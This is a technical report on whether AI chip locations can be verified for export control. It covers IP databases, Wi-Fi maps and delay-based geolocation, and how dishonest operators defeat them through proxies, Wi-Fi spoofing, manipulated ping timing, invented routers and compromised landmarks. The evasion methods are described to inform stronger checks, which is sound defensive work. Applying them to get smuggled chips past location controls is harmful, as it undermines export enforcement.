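Every machine on the internet uses an IP address, a number that its network operator assigns. Geolocation databases match ranges of these addresses to places. *Longitudinal Study of an IP Geolocation Database* (2021) notes that commercial providers keep their methods private, but probably combine registration records, machine names, network structure, delay measurements and information from network operators. Operators can publish a geofeed, a file that lists where they use each range of addresses. Some database entries may therefore depend on what the operator reports, and a large data-center company may be its own network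 operator.

*A Study of Geolocation Databases* (2010) found that the provider of every IP address database it examined claimed to identify the country correctly at least 97% of the time and the city at least 80% of the time, but outsiders had little data with which to check. *Differences in Online Course Usage and IP Geolocation Bias* (2019) quotes two studies from 2011 that disagreed about the country figures. Shavitt and Zilberman found that no database came close to its claimed accuracy, while Poese and colleagues accepted the country-level claims but rejected the city-level ones. *HLOC* (2017) checked the locations that databases gave for routers, the machines that forward internet traffic. Where it could verify a router's location by measurement, 44% of the locations in one database were wrong, compared with about 12% in another.

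More recent country-level figures are better. *Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, 2026) compared four databases against 37,302 observations from measurement probes and schools in 175 countries. Each database gave the wrong country in fewer than 1% of cases. The typical distance error depended mainly on the kind of network.

| Database | Median error, fixed networks | Median error, mobile networks |
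|---|---|---|
| IP2Location | 3 km | 186 km |
| IPinfo | 8 km | 179 km |
| MaxMind GeoLite2 | 13 km | 204 km |
| DB-IP | 16 km | 207 km |

This is partly because a database gives one location to a whole range of addresses, even if the machines using them are far apart. In Asia, errors exceeded 100 km in 53–61% of observations, compared with 9–20% in Europe, but most of the Asian errors stayed within the right country. The wrong-country errors tended to cluster in particular address ranges. For example, two of the databases each gave a United States location for 167 observations from satellite connections in Fiji.

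The error rate below 1% applies to addresses that nobody was using to mislead the database, so it does not show that a database can verify a claim such as "in Japan". Nabi and colleagues removed addresses that appeared in more than one place, to exclude proxies and shared connections. Their sample of probes and schools may also not represent data centers well.

A proxy defeats the check even if the database is perfect. If a chip in Shanghai sends its signed replies through a computer in Tokyo, the verifier looks up the Tokyo computer's address, and the database correctly places that computer in Tokyo. The check fails because it assumes that the address belongs to the machine that signed the reply. Companies sell access to proxies in many countries, though a large measurement study cast doubt on whether the proxies are really in the countries advertised. As with any relay, the verifier can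 detect the detour only from the delay it adds.

Address checks also reduce privacy. An IP address identifies the network operator and, on a fixed network, often places the site within a few kilometers. An honest chip operator may therefore reveal the site's city, although the address does not prove which country the chip is in.

### Wi-Fi maps

Wi-Fi access points broadcast identifiers that usually stay the same. Phones that know their position from GPS or cell towers report the identifiers they detect, along with the signal strengths, and companies such as Apple and Google compile these reports into a map. A device without a GPS reading can then send one of these companies a list of nearby identifiers. Rye and Levin (2024), in *Surveilling the Masses with Wi-Fi-Based Positioning Systems*, explain that Google's service calculates the device's position from the list, while Apple's returns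 the access points' locations so that the device can calculate its own position.

The verifier has to trust that the device detected those access points, and neither service requires proof. Apple's would even answer a single request, sent from a computer on one continent, about access points on two others.

Real radio reception would not prove a chip's location either, because an access point can broadcast another one's identifier. Rye and Levin recount a 2009 study in which Tippenhauer and others tested Skyhook, the service that Apple devices used at the time. The researchers set up access points with identifiers copied from a distant city, and nearby Apple devices calculated that they were in that city. The researchers also added false entries to Skyhook's map. Feng and others later misled devices that used Google's, Apple's and Microsoft's services as well, by jamming the genuine access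 points nearby.

Access points could defend against this by proving their identity with a secret key and timing their exchanges with the device, but they would then be landmark servers with a very short range. Existing Wi-Fi maps do not work that way. Server GPUs also lack Wi-Fi radios, so somebody would have to add one or let the host computer supply a list of nearby access points, which the owner could fake. In *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, published by Semiconductor Engineering, Mike Borza of the chip-design company Synopsys says that radio-based tracking would require up-to-date maps and a lot of software, and that people who wanted to keep using their devices could easily defeat it.

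Wi-Fi location maps can also expose sites whose operators never agreed to take part. Rye and Levin collected the locations of about 491 million access point identifiers from Apple's service without starting from a list of known access points, and over a year they located more than two billion. They needed no Apple device or special access. They could follow equipment as it moved by repeating their queries, and they found what appeared to be soldiers' personal devices at military positions in Ukraine. Apple has since given owners a way to opt out.

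Anyone who obtained a list of the Wi-Fi access points near a data center could use it to look up the building, even if the operator had disclosed only the country to BIS.

### Catching a careless diverter

These checks can still catch smugglers who don't expect them or don't prepare for them. Looking up an address costs almost nothing. If a chip sold for use in Malaysia connects from a Chinese address, the exporter has good reason to investigate, because a smuggler is unlikely to fake that result. A Malaysian address is much weaker evidence, because a careful smuggler would arrange one.

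Suppose that 50 of 1,000 chips have been diverted to China and that half of those connect without a proxy. The lookup then flags 25 diverted chips. If the database gives the wrong country for 1% of the other 950 chips, the lookup also flags nine or ten of them, though few of these would appear to be in China. Roughly 70% of the flagged chips would have been diverted. The other 25 diverted chips would be among the 965 or so that passed, so passing would reduce the chance that a chip had been diverted only from 5% to about 2.6%. Real errors would probably be less evenly spread, because one bad database entry could flag every chip in a compliant data center.

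GPS and Wi-Fi could provide similar clues if a server already had the necessary equipment. If a smuggler moved the server without changing its software, the server would report coordinates in China or access points that the map places in Shenzhen. Humphreys and colleagues suggest that a receiver could also flag jumps of more than about 100 nanoseconds in GPS time, which would reveal some crude spoofing. Both methods reveal much more about an honest operator's site than its country, so the operator has reason to offer them only as an option, perhaps to settle a dispute.

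AI Frontiers argues that even imperfect location checks could help BIS, which has few enforcement staff, decide where to look first. IP address lookups and GPS readings seem suited to this. Given the database errors and the GPS interference around the Baltic, though, a suspicious result should lead to a timed check or an inspection before anyone treats it as proof of smuggling.

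## Locating a machine by internet delay, from 2001

Advertisers and broadcasters wanted to know where internet users were long before anyone proposed timing AI chips. Researchers tried to locate users' machines by sending pings, short messages that a machine echoes back automatically, and comparing the round-trip times with known distances. They assumed that the target, the machine they were trying to locate, was honest, meaning that it answered as fast as it could and had no stake in the result. Their findings therefore show how much can be learned from ordinary internet delay when nobody is trying to cheat.

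### GeoPing's table of delays

Network engineers used to think that internet delay depended little on distance, because traffic took roundabout routes and waited in queues. In *An Investigation of Geographic Mapping Techniques for Internet Hosts* (2001), Padmanabhan and Subramanian suspected that better connections had changed this, at least in the United States. They traced paths from Austin, Boston and Palo Alto to university servers and found that the great majority were not much longer than the straight-line distance.

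Their method, GeoPing, uses a table of delays to machines at known places. Fourteen probe machines around the country pinged 265 university web servers, and the shortest round-trip time from each probe became part of a server's signature. To locate a new machine, GeoPing measures its signature from the same probes and looks for the most similar one in the table. If the two signatures are (*d*₁, …, *d*₁₄) and (*e*₁, …, *e*₁₄), it chooses the server with the smallest value of

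√((*d*₁ − *e*₁)² + … + (*d*₁₄ − *e*₁₄)²)

and reports that server's location.

GeoPing never converts a delay into a distance, because Padmanabhan and Subramanian had looked for a formula and decided that the relationship was too loose. More than 90% of the machines that replied within 5 ms were within 50 km of the probe, but for delays above 40 ms, a distance estimate needed a margin of at least 300–400 km to be right 70% of the time.

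The estimates improved as the researchers added probes, up to about seven to nine. With seven, the best quarter of the estimates were within roughly 150 km of the true location. GeoPing can only return a place in its table. If the table contains Tokyo and Osaka but not Nagoya, GeoPing will place a machine in Nagoya in one of those two cities, with no indication of the possible error.

### Constraint-based geolocation

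Gueye, Ziviani and colleagues (2004), in *Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts*, replaced the table with geometry. The delay bound puts the target inside a circle around each landmark, so with several landmarks it must be where all the circles overlap. But at the full speed of light in fiber the circles are often too large to be useful. Constraint-based geolocation, or CBG, shrinks them by learning how fast the network usually is:

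1. Each landmark measures its delay to all the other landmarks and plots the round-trip times against the known distances. It then fits a straight line, RTT = *mx* + *b*, that stays below every point but as close to the points as possible. Here *x* is the distance, *b* cannot be negative, and *m* cannot be less than 1 ms per 100 km, the limit for fiber.
2. Each landmark pings the target and uses its own line to convert the RTT into a distance, (RTT − *b*) / *m*.
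3. CBG draws a disk with that radius around each landmark.
4. It reports the region that all the disks share. If the user needs a single point, CBG gives the region's center.

The constant *b* is the delay added to every reply regardless of distance, and *m* reflects how direct the routes are. The landmarks can repeat the calibration as conditions change. If the disks have no region in common, CBG gives no answer, which Gueye and colleagues consider better than giving a very inaccurate one. A verifier could treat the lack of an answer as a failure to prove the claim.

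Gueye and colleagues tested CBG on 95 machines in the continental United States and 42 in Western Europe, treating each machine in turn as the target and the others as landmarks. The median error was 95 km in the United States and 22 km in Western Europe, compared with about 150 km and 100 km for methods like GeoPing. 80% of the errors were below 277 km in the United States and 134 km in Western Europe. The regions in which CBG placed the targets were still fairly large. About 80% of the American ones covered less than 100,000 km², slightly more than the area of Portugal, and 80% of the European ones covered up to 10,000 km². A Stanford networking class repeated the study in 2018 and got similar results, according to the bibliographic note for Gueye and colleagues' paper.

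The region always contained the target in these experiments, but this may be a result of the setup. By the paper's description, the researchers fitted each landmark's line to all the machines in the data set, apparently including the one they later treated as the target. A line that runs below the target's own point can't underestimate the target's distance. A chip that wasn't used in the calibration could therefore fall outside its region.

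### Three landmarks and a chip in Osaka

Suppose a company claims its chip is in Japan, and the chip is in Osaka. Landmarks in Tokyo, Fukuoka and Sapporo measure round-trip times of 10, 10 and 20 ms (figures invented for this example). At fiber speed, each millisecond of round-trip time allows a distance of up to 100 km.

For the calibrated version, suppose Tokyo's line has a fixed delay of 2 ms and allows 65 km for each further millisecond. Tokyo's radius is then (10 − 2) × 65 = 520 km. Fukuoka's line has a fixed delay of 3 ms and Sapporo's has one of 4 ms, and both allow 75 km for each further millisecond.

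| Landmark | RTT | Radius at fiber speed | Calibrated radius | Distance to Osaka | Distance to Busan, South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 10 ms | 1,000 km | 520 km | 400 km | 970 km |
| Fukuoka | 10 ms | 1,000 km | 525 km | 490 km | 210 km |
| Sapporo | 20 ms | 2,000 km | 1,200 km | 1,060 km | 1,370 km |

At fiber speed, the disks overlap in a region of about 1.4 million km², much of it sea. Sapporo's disk contains the whole overlap of the other two, so it doesn't narrow the region. The region includes no part of China, Russia or North Korea, so the verifier can rule out those countries. But it includes Busan, in South Korea, so the verifier can't conclude that the chip is in Japan.

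The calibrated disks overlap in only about 50,000 km², covering a strip of western Japan around Osaka and Kobe and the sea on either side. Busan is now well outside the Tokyo disk. The only land left in the overlap is Japanese, so the claim appears to pass.

However, all three round-trip times are physically possible for a chip in Busan. A signal needs at least 9.7 ms to travel through fiber from Tokyo to Busan and back, and the measured time was 10 ms. Even without any cheating by its owner, a chip in Busan could produce exactly these readings if it had an unusually direct line to Tokyo and slower routes to the other two cities, and CBG would place it in Japan. This error is possible because the calibrated disk relies on the target's connection being no faster than those the landmarks have already measured, rather than on the limit used for the fiber-speed disk, which no fiber connection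 can beat.

Some methods skip the calibration and use a fixed speed of four-ninths of the speed of light in a vacuum, or about 67 km per millisecond of RTT. That would give a disk of radius 670 km around Tokyo, which also excludes Busan, but this speed too is typical of connections rather than a physical limit.

It therefore seems better to accept a country claim only if the fiber-speed region supports it, and to use the calibrated region to decide which chips to investigate. Using a nearby landmark is a safer way to shrink the region. Like any smaller region, the calibrated one also reveals more about the site, in this case that the chip is probably near Osaka. Gueye and colleagues suggested that a location service could give less privileged users a coarser region, but whoever calculates that region still sees the finer one.

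### Where the extra milliseconds come from

Queuing delay is the easiest extra delay to remove. The wait at a router changes from moment to moment, so if a landmark sends enough pings, some will get through almost without waiting. Padmanabhan and Subramanian found that the shortest time usually stopped falling after 10–15 pings. Gueye and colleagues used the 2.5th percentile of delays measured over ten weeks in Europe and one day in the United States. A verifier could do the same with a chip, but repeated readings would also reveal more about its site.

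Taking the minimum doesn't remove delay that affects every ping. If two network companies exchange traffic only in a distant city, every message between them makes the same detour. Calibration partly corrects for this, but it works well only if the target's routes resemble those between landmarks.

A slow connection at the target's end adds delay to every landmark's reading. In 2001 the main examples were dial-up and satellite links. The time an AI chip takes to sign a challenge also adds delay to every reading.

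Shared routes can also make machines in different cities hard to tell apart. When Gueye and colleagues tried to locate a machine in Porto, they got a region of about 57,000 km² around Lisbon, roughly two-thirds the size of Portugal. Traffic between Porto and the other landmarks apparently all passed through Lisbon, so delays to Porto from elsewhere in Europe looked like delays to Lisbon plus 5 ms. Locating the machine more precisely would have required a landmark whose traffic reached Porto by another route, so more landmarks in Paris or Berlin would not have helped. Machines in Pullman, Washington, and Bozeman, Montana, were similarly hard to distinguish from one in Seattle.

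Adding landmarks also reduces the average error, but in both of Gueye and colleagues' data sets the improvement was small after about 30. Large gaps between landmarks can be much worse than having slightly too few. If all the landmarks are on a different continent from the target, the estimate can be wrong by thousands of kilometers.

### Routers and probabilities

The route a message takes can give more information about a machine's location than the total delay alone. The traceroute tool lists the routers a message passes through and the time to each. In *Towards IP Geolocation Using Delay and Topology Measurements* (2006), Katz-Bassett and colleagues used these times to estimate the positions of the routers and the target together. For example, if the last router before the target must be in Lisbon, the target must be close enough to Lisbon for a message to cover the final step in the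 measured time. They reported a median error of 67 km for a set of university machines, compared with 228 km for the best earlier method. They also found that the error of earlier methods depended heavily on the target's distance from the nearest landmark.

Router names can also indicate location, since network companies often include a city or airport code in them. Padmanabhan and Subramanian tested this too, assigning each target the location of the last router whose location they could identify. The median error was 102 km for university servers but 590 km for visitors to a television-listings website. Many of those visitors connected through proxies, including those that the internet provider AOL kept in Virginia for customers across the country. *Leveraging Traceroute Inconsistencies to Improve IP Geolocation* (2025) continues this work with GeoTrace, which corrects location errors along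 a traceroute without sending more probes.

Other methods replace CBG's disks with more flexible shapes. *Geolocalization on the Internet through Constraint Satisfaction*, by Wong, Stoyanov and Sirer, combines constraints on where a machine can be with constraints on where it cannot be. Spotter, which Laki and colleagues presented in 2011, estimates how likely each distance is for a given delay. Each landmark then produces a blurred ring instead of a disk, and the target is most likely where the rings overlap.

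These methods use more of the information in each measurement, because a slow reply usually comes from farther away. But a verifier can't rely on this, because a nearby chip can also reply slowly. Only the outer edge of CBG's disk corresponds to a physical limit, and only if CBG calculates it from the speed of signals in fiber.

### Kilometers and countries

Median error in kilometers is the usual measure of these methods, but a claim about which country a chip is in depends on how often they get the country right. *Where are you?*, from APNIC, which allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, makes a similar point about an Australian law on social media. A company that only needs to know whether a user is in Australia does not necessarily need a precise position.

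The two measures can differ a lot. An error of 95 km in Kansas still places a machine in the United States, while an error of 22 km in Geneva could place it in France. A median also doesn't show how large the worst half of the errors are, and those are the most likely to put a machine in the wrong country.

Most recent tests use RIPE Atlas, a network of small measurement devices that volunteers and organizations host around the world. *Trust, But Verify, Operator-Reported Geolocation* (2024) counts 12,903 of them in 180 countries as of May 2024. RIPE NCC, the registry behind the network, also runs IPmap, a location service that includes a method that places a target near the device that gets the fastest reply. Du, Candela and colleagues report in *RIPE IPmap Active Geolocation* that 80.3% of its answers were accurate to the city level. Candela (2020), in *Mechanism and Performance Evaluation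 of RIPE IPmap Active Geolocation*, cites a 2018 study of web tracking in which IPmap got the country right 99.58% of the time and the continent right every time.

At that rate, about four honest chips in 1,000 would appear to be in the wrong country. That is encouraging, but the two studies used different sets of machines, and Candela developed the method himself. IPmap returned a location for only 78.5% of the core network addresses in Du and colleagues' coverage test. Routers often ignore pings, but a chip in a verification scheme would have to reply, so coverage should be less of a problem for chips.

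Claims of much finer accuracy have held up less well. *Replication* (2023) retested two techniques, one said to reach street-level accuracy and the other said to locate millions of addresses from a few hundred measurement points. It found that neither result was achievable on the current internet with public measurement equipment. This failure matters little for claims about which country a chip is in. It may reassure operators who want to hide their street address, but it doesn't show what someone with better-placed private landmarks could do.

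Delay measurements can also test the databases that websites use to look up where an internet address is located. If a device gets a reply too quickly for the distance to the listed location, the listing must be wrong. *RIPE Atlas Measurements and Geolocation Providers* (Marques and Gasser, 2026) compared six months of delays with four databases and found mostly stable levels of agreement. IPinfo agreed with the measurements most often, ahead of the runner-up by 5.4 percentage points for the older IPv4 addresses and 11.5 points for the newer IPv6 ones. Both researchers work for IPinfo, so an independent comparison would be useful.

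Accuracy varies considerably between continents. The early results for GeoPing and CBG came only from the United States and Western Europe, and Gueye and colleagues warned against extrapolating them to regions with poorer connections. Candela, Gregori and colleagues (2019) used RIPE Atlas to study areas that earlier work had largely ignored. They found that the geographical characteristics of internet routes differ by region, and suggested calibrating a separate model for each. They also found that spreading landmarks evenly can matter as much as measuring accurately.

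The recorded locations of the landmarks may be wrong. *Trust, But Verify, Operator-Reported Geolocation* found that about 1.5% of RIPE Atlas devices were not where their hosts reported, and the effect is worst in countries with few devices. A disk centered on the wrong point can exclude the target's true location, even if its radius is calculated using the speed of light in fiber. An exporter that ran its own landmarks could avoid this by checking where they were.

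Nabi and colleagues found large errors in address databases for Asia, but most of these errors stayed within the right country. Errors are more likely to cross a border when the territory is small. Two of the databases each placed 15 observations from the Turks and Caicos Islands in Jamaica.

In regions where internet routes take long detours and landmarks are scarce, delay methods would more often produce disks that cross a border. If the verifier accepts only claims that can be proved from the speed of signals in fiber, an honest operator in such a region is more likely to fail the check than one in Western Europe with an identical chip.

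## Tests of delay-based location against dishonest machines, from 2009

By the end of the 2000s, streaming services and gambling sites used internet location to restrict access, so some users had a reason to fake their location. Muir and van Oorschot (2009), in *Internet Geolocation*, surveyed the ways a user could evade each kind of method, concentrating on address registries, browser data and routing information. They also showed that a small program in a web page could make a browser connect back directly and reveal its real address, even when the user was browsing through the anonymity network Tor. They concluded that no existing proposal withstood every kind of adversary, but they did not test any attack on delay measurements, and the first such test came a year later.

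### A target that adds delay and a target that owns a network

Gill, Ganjali and colleagues modeled two kinds of attacker in *Dude, where's that IP?* (2010). The weaker one, based on a home user, could only delay its replies. The stronger one, based on a cloud provider, also had several network addresses, could invent routers inside its own wide-area network, and could influence where traffic entered that network. Both knew the location algorithm and the position of every landmark, but neither could tamper with the landmarks.

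The first experiment simulated an attack on CBG, the method that draws a disk around each landmark and reports the center of the overlap. It used delays from 50 machines on PlanetLab, a research network. Each machine took a turn as the target, with the other 49 as landmarks, and tried to appear in 50 other places, for a total of 2,500 attempts. Within North America, CBG typically placed the target 1,143 km from where it was trying to appear, or 671 km if the target knew the formula each landmark used to turn delay into distance.

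Errors of that size can still place a target in the wrong country. Three of the targets were in Canada, and they appeared to be in the United States in 65% of attempts without the formulas and 89% with them.

Added delay makes the overlap larger, so the verifier can detect it by looking for unusually large overlaps. When Gill and colleagues discarded every result with an overlap above 1 million km², they caught 64% of the attempts made without the formulas and 83% of those made with them. The test worked badly for short moves. Without the formulas, it caught only 26% of attempts to move less than 1,000 km, which is not much less than the distance from Osaka to Shanghai.

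The stronger cheat had no advantage against CBG but did much better against methods that also locate the routers along the way. Gill and colleagues simulated a network with four entry points and 14 invented internal routers. They used it to make each of 80 targets, 30 of them in Europe, appear to be at 11 places in the United States, with other American PlanetLab machines as landmarks. Every European target appeared to be in the United States, with a median error of 929 km. If the method also used the city codes in router names, which a network's owner can choose, half the attempts landed within 50 km of the intended place.

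The size test did not help here because the median region shrank from about 102,000 km² to about 50,000 km². Gill and colleagues suggested looking for unusually indirect routes instead, but warned that a clever adversary could design its network to avoid them.

The simulated replies from European targets took at least as long as light in fiber would need. For Paris, about 5,800 km from New York, that minimum is 58 ms for the round trip. The method misplaced the targets because it divided the time among routers that did not exist. The total time alone would have shown only that the target was within 5,800 km of New York, which could not have confirmed that it was in the United States.

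*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* proposes using route traces and router names as additional evidence of an AI chip's location. Gill and colleagues' results suggest that a verifier should use such evidence only to question a claimed location, never as a reason to accept a doubtful one.

### Why a best guess moves and an upper bound does not

A hypothetical straight road has landmarks at kilometer 0 and kilometer 1,000 and a border at kilometer 300. A chip is at kilometer 200, on the prohibited side. Honest readings show that it is at most 250 km from the first landmark and at most 850 km from the second, so it must be between kilometers 150 and 250. The best guess is the midpoint, kilometer 200.

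Now suppose the owner delays the first reading until that landmark's limit rises to 650 km. The chip could then be anywhere between kilometers 150 and 650, and the midpoint moves to kilometer 400, across the border. A verifier that checks only the midpoint will accept the false claim, but one that requires the whole range to be on the permitted side will reject it, because the range still includes the chip's true position.

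The same holds on a map. Added delay can only enlarge the disks, so the new overlap contains all of the old one. If the new overlap fits inside the permitted region, so do the old overlap and the chip. Gill and colleagues noted one consequence of this. If all the landmarks were in North America, added delay could not make a European target appear to be there. They recommended putting landmarks inside the region the verifier wants to protect.

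A false claim can pass an upper-bound check if one of the check's assumptions fails. The signal might travel faster than the verifier assumed, the reply might leave before the challenge arrives, a copy of the key might be somewhere else, or a landmark might report the wrong time.

Calibrated disks are vulnerable to the first of these failures, as the Busan example showed, and the error can be large. Weinberg, Cho and colleagues (2018), in *How to Catch when Proxies Lie*, describe a landmark whose calibration line corresponds to 93.5 km per millisecond each way, less than half the speed of light in fiber. If a landmark in Osaka had that calibration and a chip in Shanghai replied over perfectly direct fiber, the landmark's disk would have a radius of about 640 km, less than half the true distance to the chip.

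### Replies that look faster than they are

*Accurate Manipulation of Delay-based Internet Geolocation* (Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot, 2017) showed that a target can shorten the delays measured by ordinary ping tools, whereas Gill and colleagues had assumed that a cheat could only lengthen them. Some tools write the sending time into the message and read it back from the reply, so the target can change the time that the landmark uses to calculate the delay. Others store the time themselves but send predictable messages, so a target can reply before the message arrives. The second weakness allows distance fraud, which Brands and Chaum had prevented in 1994 with random challenges.

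Abdou and his coauthors applied these manipulations to recorded delays between 144 PlanetLab machines around the world. They used 122 machines as landmarks and 51 as cheats, with some in both roles. Each cheat tried to appear in 50 places, for 2,550 attempts in total, and half of these places were at least 7,600 km away. The table gives the median distance between the place where the cheat tried to appear and the location reported by CBG, GeoPing and SegPoly. SegPoly fits curves to delay instead of a straight line.

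| What the cheat can do | CBG | GeoPing | SegPoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add delay, as in Gill and colleagues' study | 6,300 km | 6,700 km | 5,350 km |
| Add delay, with a better model of internet speeds | 3,800 km | 3,100 km | 3,600 km |
| Add or remove delay | 1,100 km | 1,800 km | 2,250 km |
| Add or remove delay, and measure its own delays to the landmarks | 700 km | 1,630 km | 2,200 km |

The errors in the first row are much larger than those Gill and colleagues reported, probably because these cheats aimed for false locations across the world and errors grow with distance. The second cheat was more accurate but also easier to spot. Its median CBG region covered 17.3 million km², slightly more than the area of Russia.

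Removing delay made cheats harder to catch. With a limit of 2 million km², CBG would have accepted 71% of the third cheat's false locations while rejecting 8% of honest machines.

Abdou and colleagues recommend two simple defenses. Each landmark should keep the sending time in its own memory or protect it with a cryptographic code, and it should put unpredictable data in every message. An AI chip that signs a fresh random number meets the second requirement. If the landmark also times the exchange with its own clock, the chip's owner can only add delay, which doesn't help against an upper-bound check.

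The larger cheats would be possible again in a scheme that used signatures to identify the chip but ordinary pings to time it, or in one where the landmark relied on the time reported by the chip. IAPS describes delay methods in simplified terms as the chip sending a short message that includes the current time, and notes that who starts the exchange could affect security. Having the landmark start it is safer, because otherwise an owner who controlled the chip's clock could make the message's travel time look shorter.

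### Client Presence Verification

Two years earlier, the same researchers had designed a check specifically for dishonest machines. In Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot's *CPV* (2015), the cheat fully controls its own device, can manipulate delays, and can hide behind a public proxy or virtual private network (VPN). Client Presence Verification, or CPV, asks only whether the device is inside a particular triangle:

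1. The device claims a location, and the verifier picks three landmarks that form a triangle around it.
2. The landmarks estimate their one-way delays to the device and to each other. For each connection they use the faster direction and treat each millisecond as 1 km.
3. They calculate the area of the large triangle and of the three smaller triangles that join the device to each pair of landmarks. If the device is inside, the smaller triangles exactly fill the large one. If it is outside, their total area is greater.
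4. They repeat the measurement and accept the claim if enough rounds pass, with some tolerance for indirect routes.

Suppose the landmarks are 10 ms apart and the device is in the middle, about 5.8 ms from each. The large triangle has an area of 43.3, equal to the combined area of the three smaller ones. If the device adds delay until each reading is 8 ms, the combined area of the smaller triangles rises to 93.7 and the round fails. Some patterns of delay would flatten a triangle and reduce its area, so CPV also rejects readings that cannot form triangles and readings that put the device farther from one landmark than the other two landmarks are. Abdou argues in his thesis, *Internet Location Verification* (2018), that manipulating delays therefore doesn't help a dishonest device.

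In tests on PlanetLab machines in the United States and Canada, CPV rejected 1,749 of 1,803 false claims (97%) by machines more than 200 km from the claimed location, a high rate for a method that uses the public internet. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (Abdou and van Oorschot, 2019) later presented CPV alongside a similar technique for checking the locations of servers.

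The result is less reassuring for a data center. All the chips in one building share a location and usually a network connection, so if CPV accepts one false claim, it will probably accept the others too. CPV also compares the device's delays with those between landmarks, not with the speed of light. If the landmarks' routes to each other are roundabout and the device has more direct routes, a device outside the triangle could appear to be inside.

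The triangles were also large. The smallest that CPV could verify covered about as much ground as a circle with a radius of 400 km, or roughly 500,000 km². That is larger than Japan, so CPV at this resolution could support a claim that a chip is in Brazil but not a claim that it is in Japan. Large triangles don't guarantee privacy either, because the landmarks still record delays that somebody could use to calculate a smaller region.

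### Proxies in the wrong country

Zachary Weinberg, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, was studying internet censorship through a commercial VPN that claimed to have servers in Saudi Arabia. When he visited a gambling website, he did not get the notice that Saudi users are supposed to see. The servers were in Germany, according to the university.

Weinberg and colleagues then tested 2,269 proxy servers that seven companies advertised in 222 countries and territories. The companies had a reason to misstate locations, because it is cheaper to put servers in a few places with good hosting. Using RIPE Atlas machines as landmarks, the researchers measured delays to three on each continent to find each proxy's continent, then to 25 more chosen at random there. Most proxies ignored pings, so the researchers timed connections made through each proxy and corrected for the travel time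 between their own computer and the proxy.

They found that about a third of the servers were definitely not in the advertised country, and another third might not have been. Many were in countries such as Germany, the Netherlands and the United States. Address databases tended to match the companies' claims.

The study shows that timing can expose false country claims around the world, even when the operator doesn't cooperate. But exposing these companies was easier than verifying a chip's location would be. If a server advertised in Saudi Arabia replies to a landmark in Germany too quickly for that distance, the claim must be false. Its operator could have hidden this by delaying replies, which would have moved the server from the "definitely not" group to the uncertain one.

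An upper-bound check for AI chips would treat the uncertain group as failures. The same rule would have accepted only about a third of the proxies and would probably have rejected some honest ones. An AI chip should do better if it has a landmark nearby and answers challenges directly, so that the verifier doesn't have to estimate and subtract part of the travel time.

*Empirically Measuring Data Localization in the EU* (2025) reports much better results for BrightData, a company whose proxies run on ordinary users' devices. Of 2,319 requests, 2,314 came from the advertised country and network. However, the researchers checked the locations against MaxMind's address database, not by timing. The devices may well be where BrightData says they are, but checking the database alone wouldn't have caught the companies in Weinberg and colleagues' study.

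Weinberg and colleagues also compared location algorithms on volunteers' computers around the world and found that simpler models of delay worked better overall. They suggest that models tested on PlanetLab may look better than they are, because universities tend to have good connections. The results of the PlanetLab experiments with dishonest machines, including CPV's 97%, may be inflated for the same reason.

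### Landmarks that may lie

An upper-bound check needs honest landmarks. If a landmark reports 4 ms when the reply took 14 ms, the radius of its disk, calculated at fiber speed, shrinks from 1,400 km to 400 km, and the disk may no longer contain the chip. A landmark that gives the chip's owner the random number early has the same effect. Overstating the time is less serious because it can only cause an honest claim to fail.

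*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that attackers might break into a landmark's clock. They might also put pressure on the company that hosts the landmark. IAPS notes that landmarks are typically servers owned by cloud providers or large telecommunications companies. The chip's signature doesn't protect against either attack, because it doesn't cover the time.

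*VerLoc* (Kohls and Diaz, 2021) locates machines in decentralized networks that have no trusted landmarks. The machines measure each other, and some announce false locations and manipulate their measurements. VerLoc schedules timed exchanges between randomly chosen pairs, which makes it harder for a dishonest machine to rely on accomplices to confirm its location. It then searches for the location that best fits the distance estimates. This method may tolerate some bad readings, but unlike an upper bound on distance, it can't guarantee that a machine is inside a particular country.

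Sheng and colleagues' BFT-PoLoc (2024) tries to limit the possible error instead. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, BFT-PoLoc estimates the greatest possible distance between a machine's claimed and true locations, for each landmark and in every direction. It combines these limits into a region and can tolerate a certain percentage of compromised landmarks, a property called Byzantine fault tolerance. BFT-PoLoc uses its own formula to turn delay into distance, so its guarantee also depends on how well that formula handles an unusually fast connection.

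With ordinary disks, a verifier can allow for dishonest landmarks by counting how many disks contain each point. If at most *f* of *n* landmarks lie, the chip must be inside at least *n* − *f* of the disks, so the verifier has to consider every point inside at least that many disks, not only the points inside all of them.

In the earlier example of a chip in Osaka, the fiber-speed disks had radii of 1,000 km around Tokyo, 1,000 km around Fukuoka and 2,000 km around Sapporo, and together they ruled out China. But the Chinese port of Weihai is about 870 km from Fukuoka and 1,740 km from Sapporo, so only the Tokyo disk excludes it. If any one of the three landmarks might be reporting false data, the verifier can no longer rule out China.

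Landmarks close to the chip make the problem much simpler. If each landmark's disk lies entirely inside Japan, the verifier can require *f* + 1 of them to confirm the claim, since at least one must be honest. To tolerate one dishonest landmark, it would need two confirmations and a third landmark within range, in case the dishonest one refuses to confirm an honest claim.

Avellar and Grunewald recommend dense networks of landmarks near high-risk countries and a central registry that ties each chip to a specific location. Dense networks would help with both dishonest landmarks and slow routes. A registry would make changes easier to notice, and IAPS suggests investigating if a chip's usual reply time suddenly rises or falls. But a registry of exact sites would record what a private location claim is meant to hide. An operator could instead declare only the country and choose which landmark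 to use, because a fast reply to any honest landmark far enough from the border would be enough to confirm the country.

### The owner of a real accelerator

None of these experiments used an AI accelerator. Gill and colleagues and Abdou and colleagues simulated their attacks with delays from PlanetLab. Rajaraman and colleagues tested relays through a 5G network in simulation. Avellar and Grunewald mention a rudimentary prototype on Nvidia H100s but describe no attempt to defeat it.

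The obvious adversary to test is an owner who has a working AI chip outside the permitted region, with the chip's key still locked inside it. This owner controls the host computer and the software that carries the challenge to the chip, and can lease direct fiber to a site beside the landmark. A harder test would add help from an internet provider or one of the landmarks. If the landmarks are honest and the verifier uses a strict upper bound, the owner should fail. But in Abdou and colleagues' study of ping, the tools failed because they relied on information the target could change, not because the geometry was wrong. An attempt to defeat a real chip might uncover a similar mistake in its firmware.

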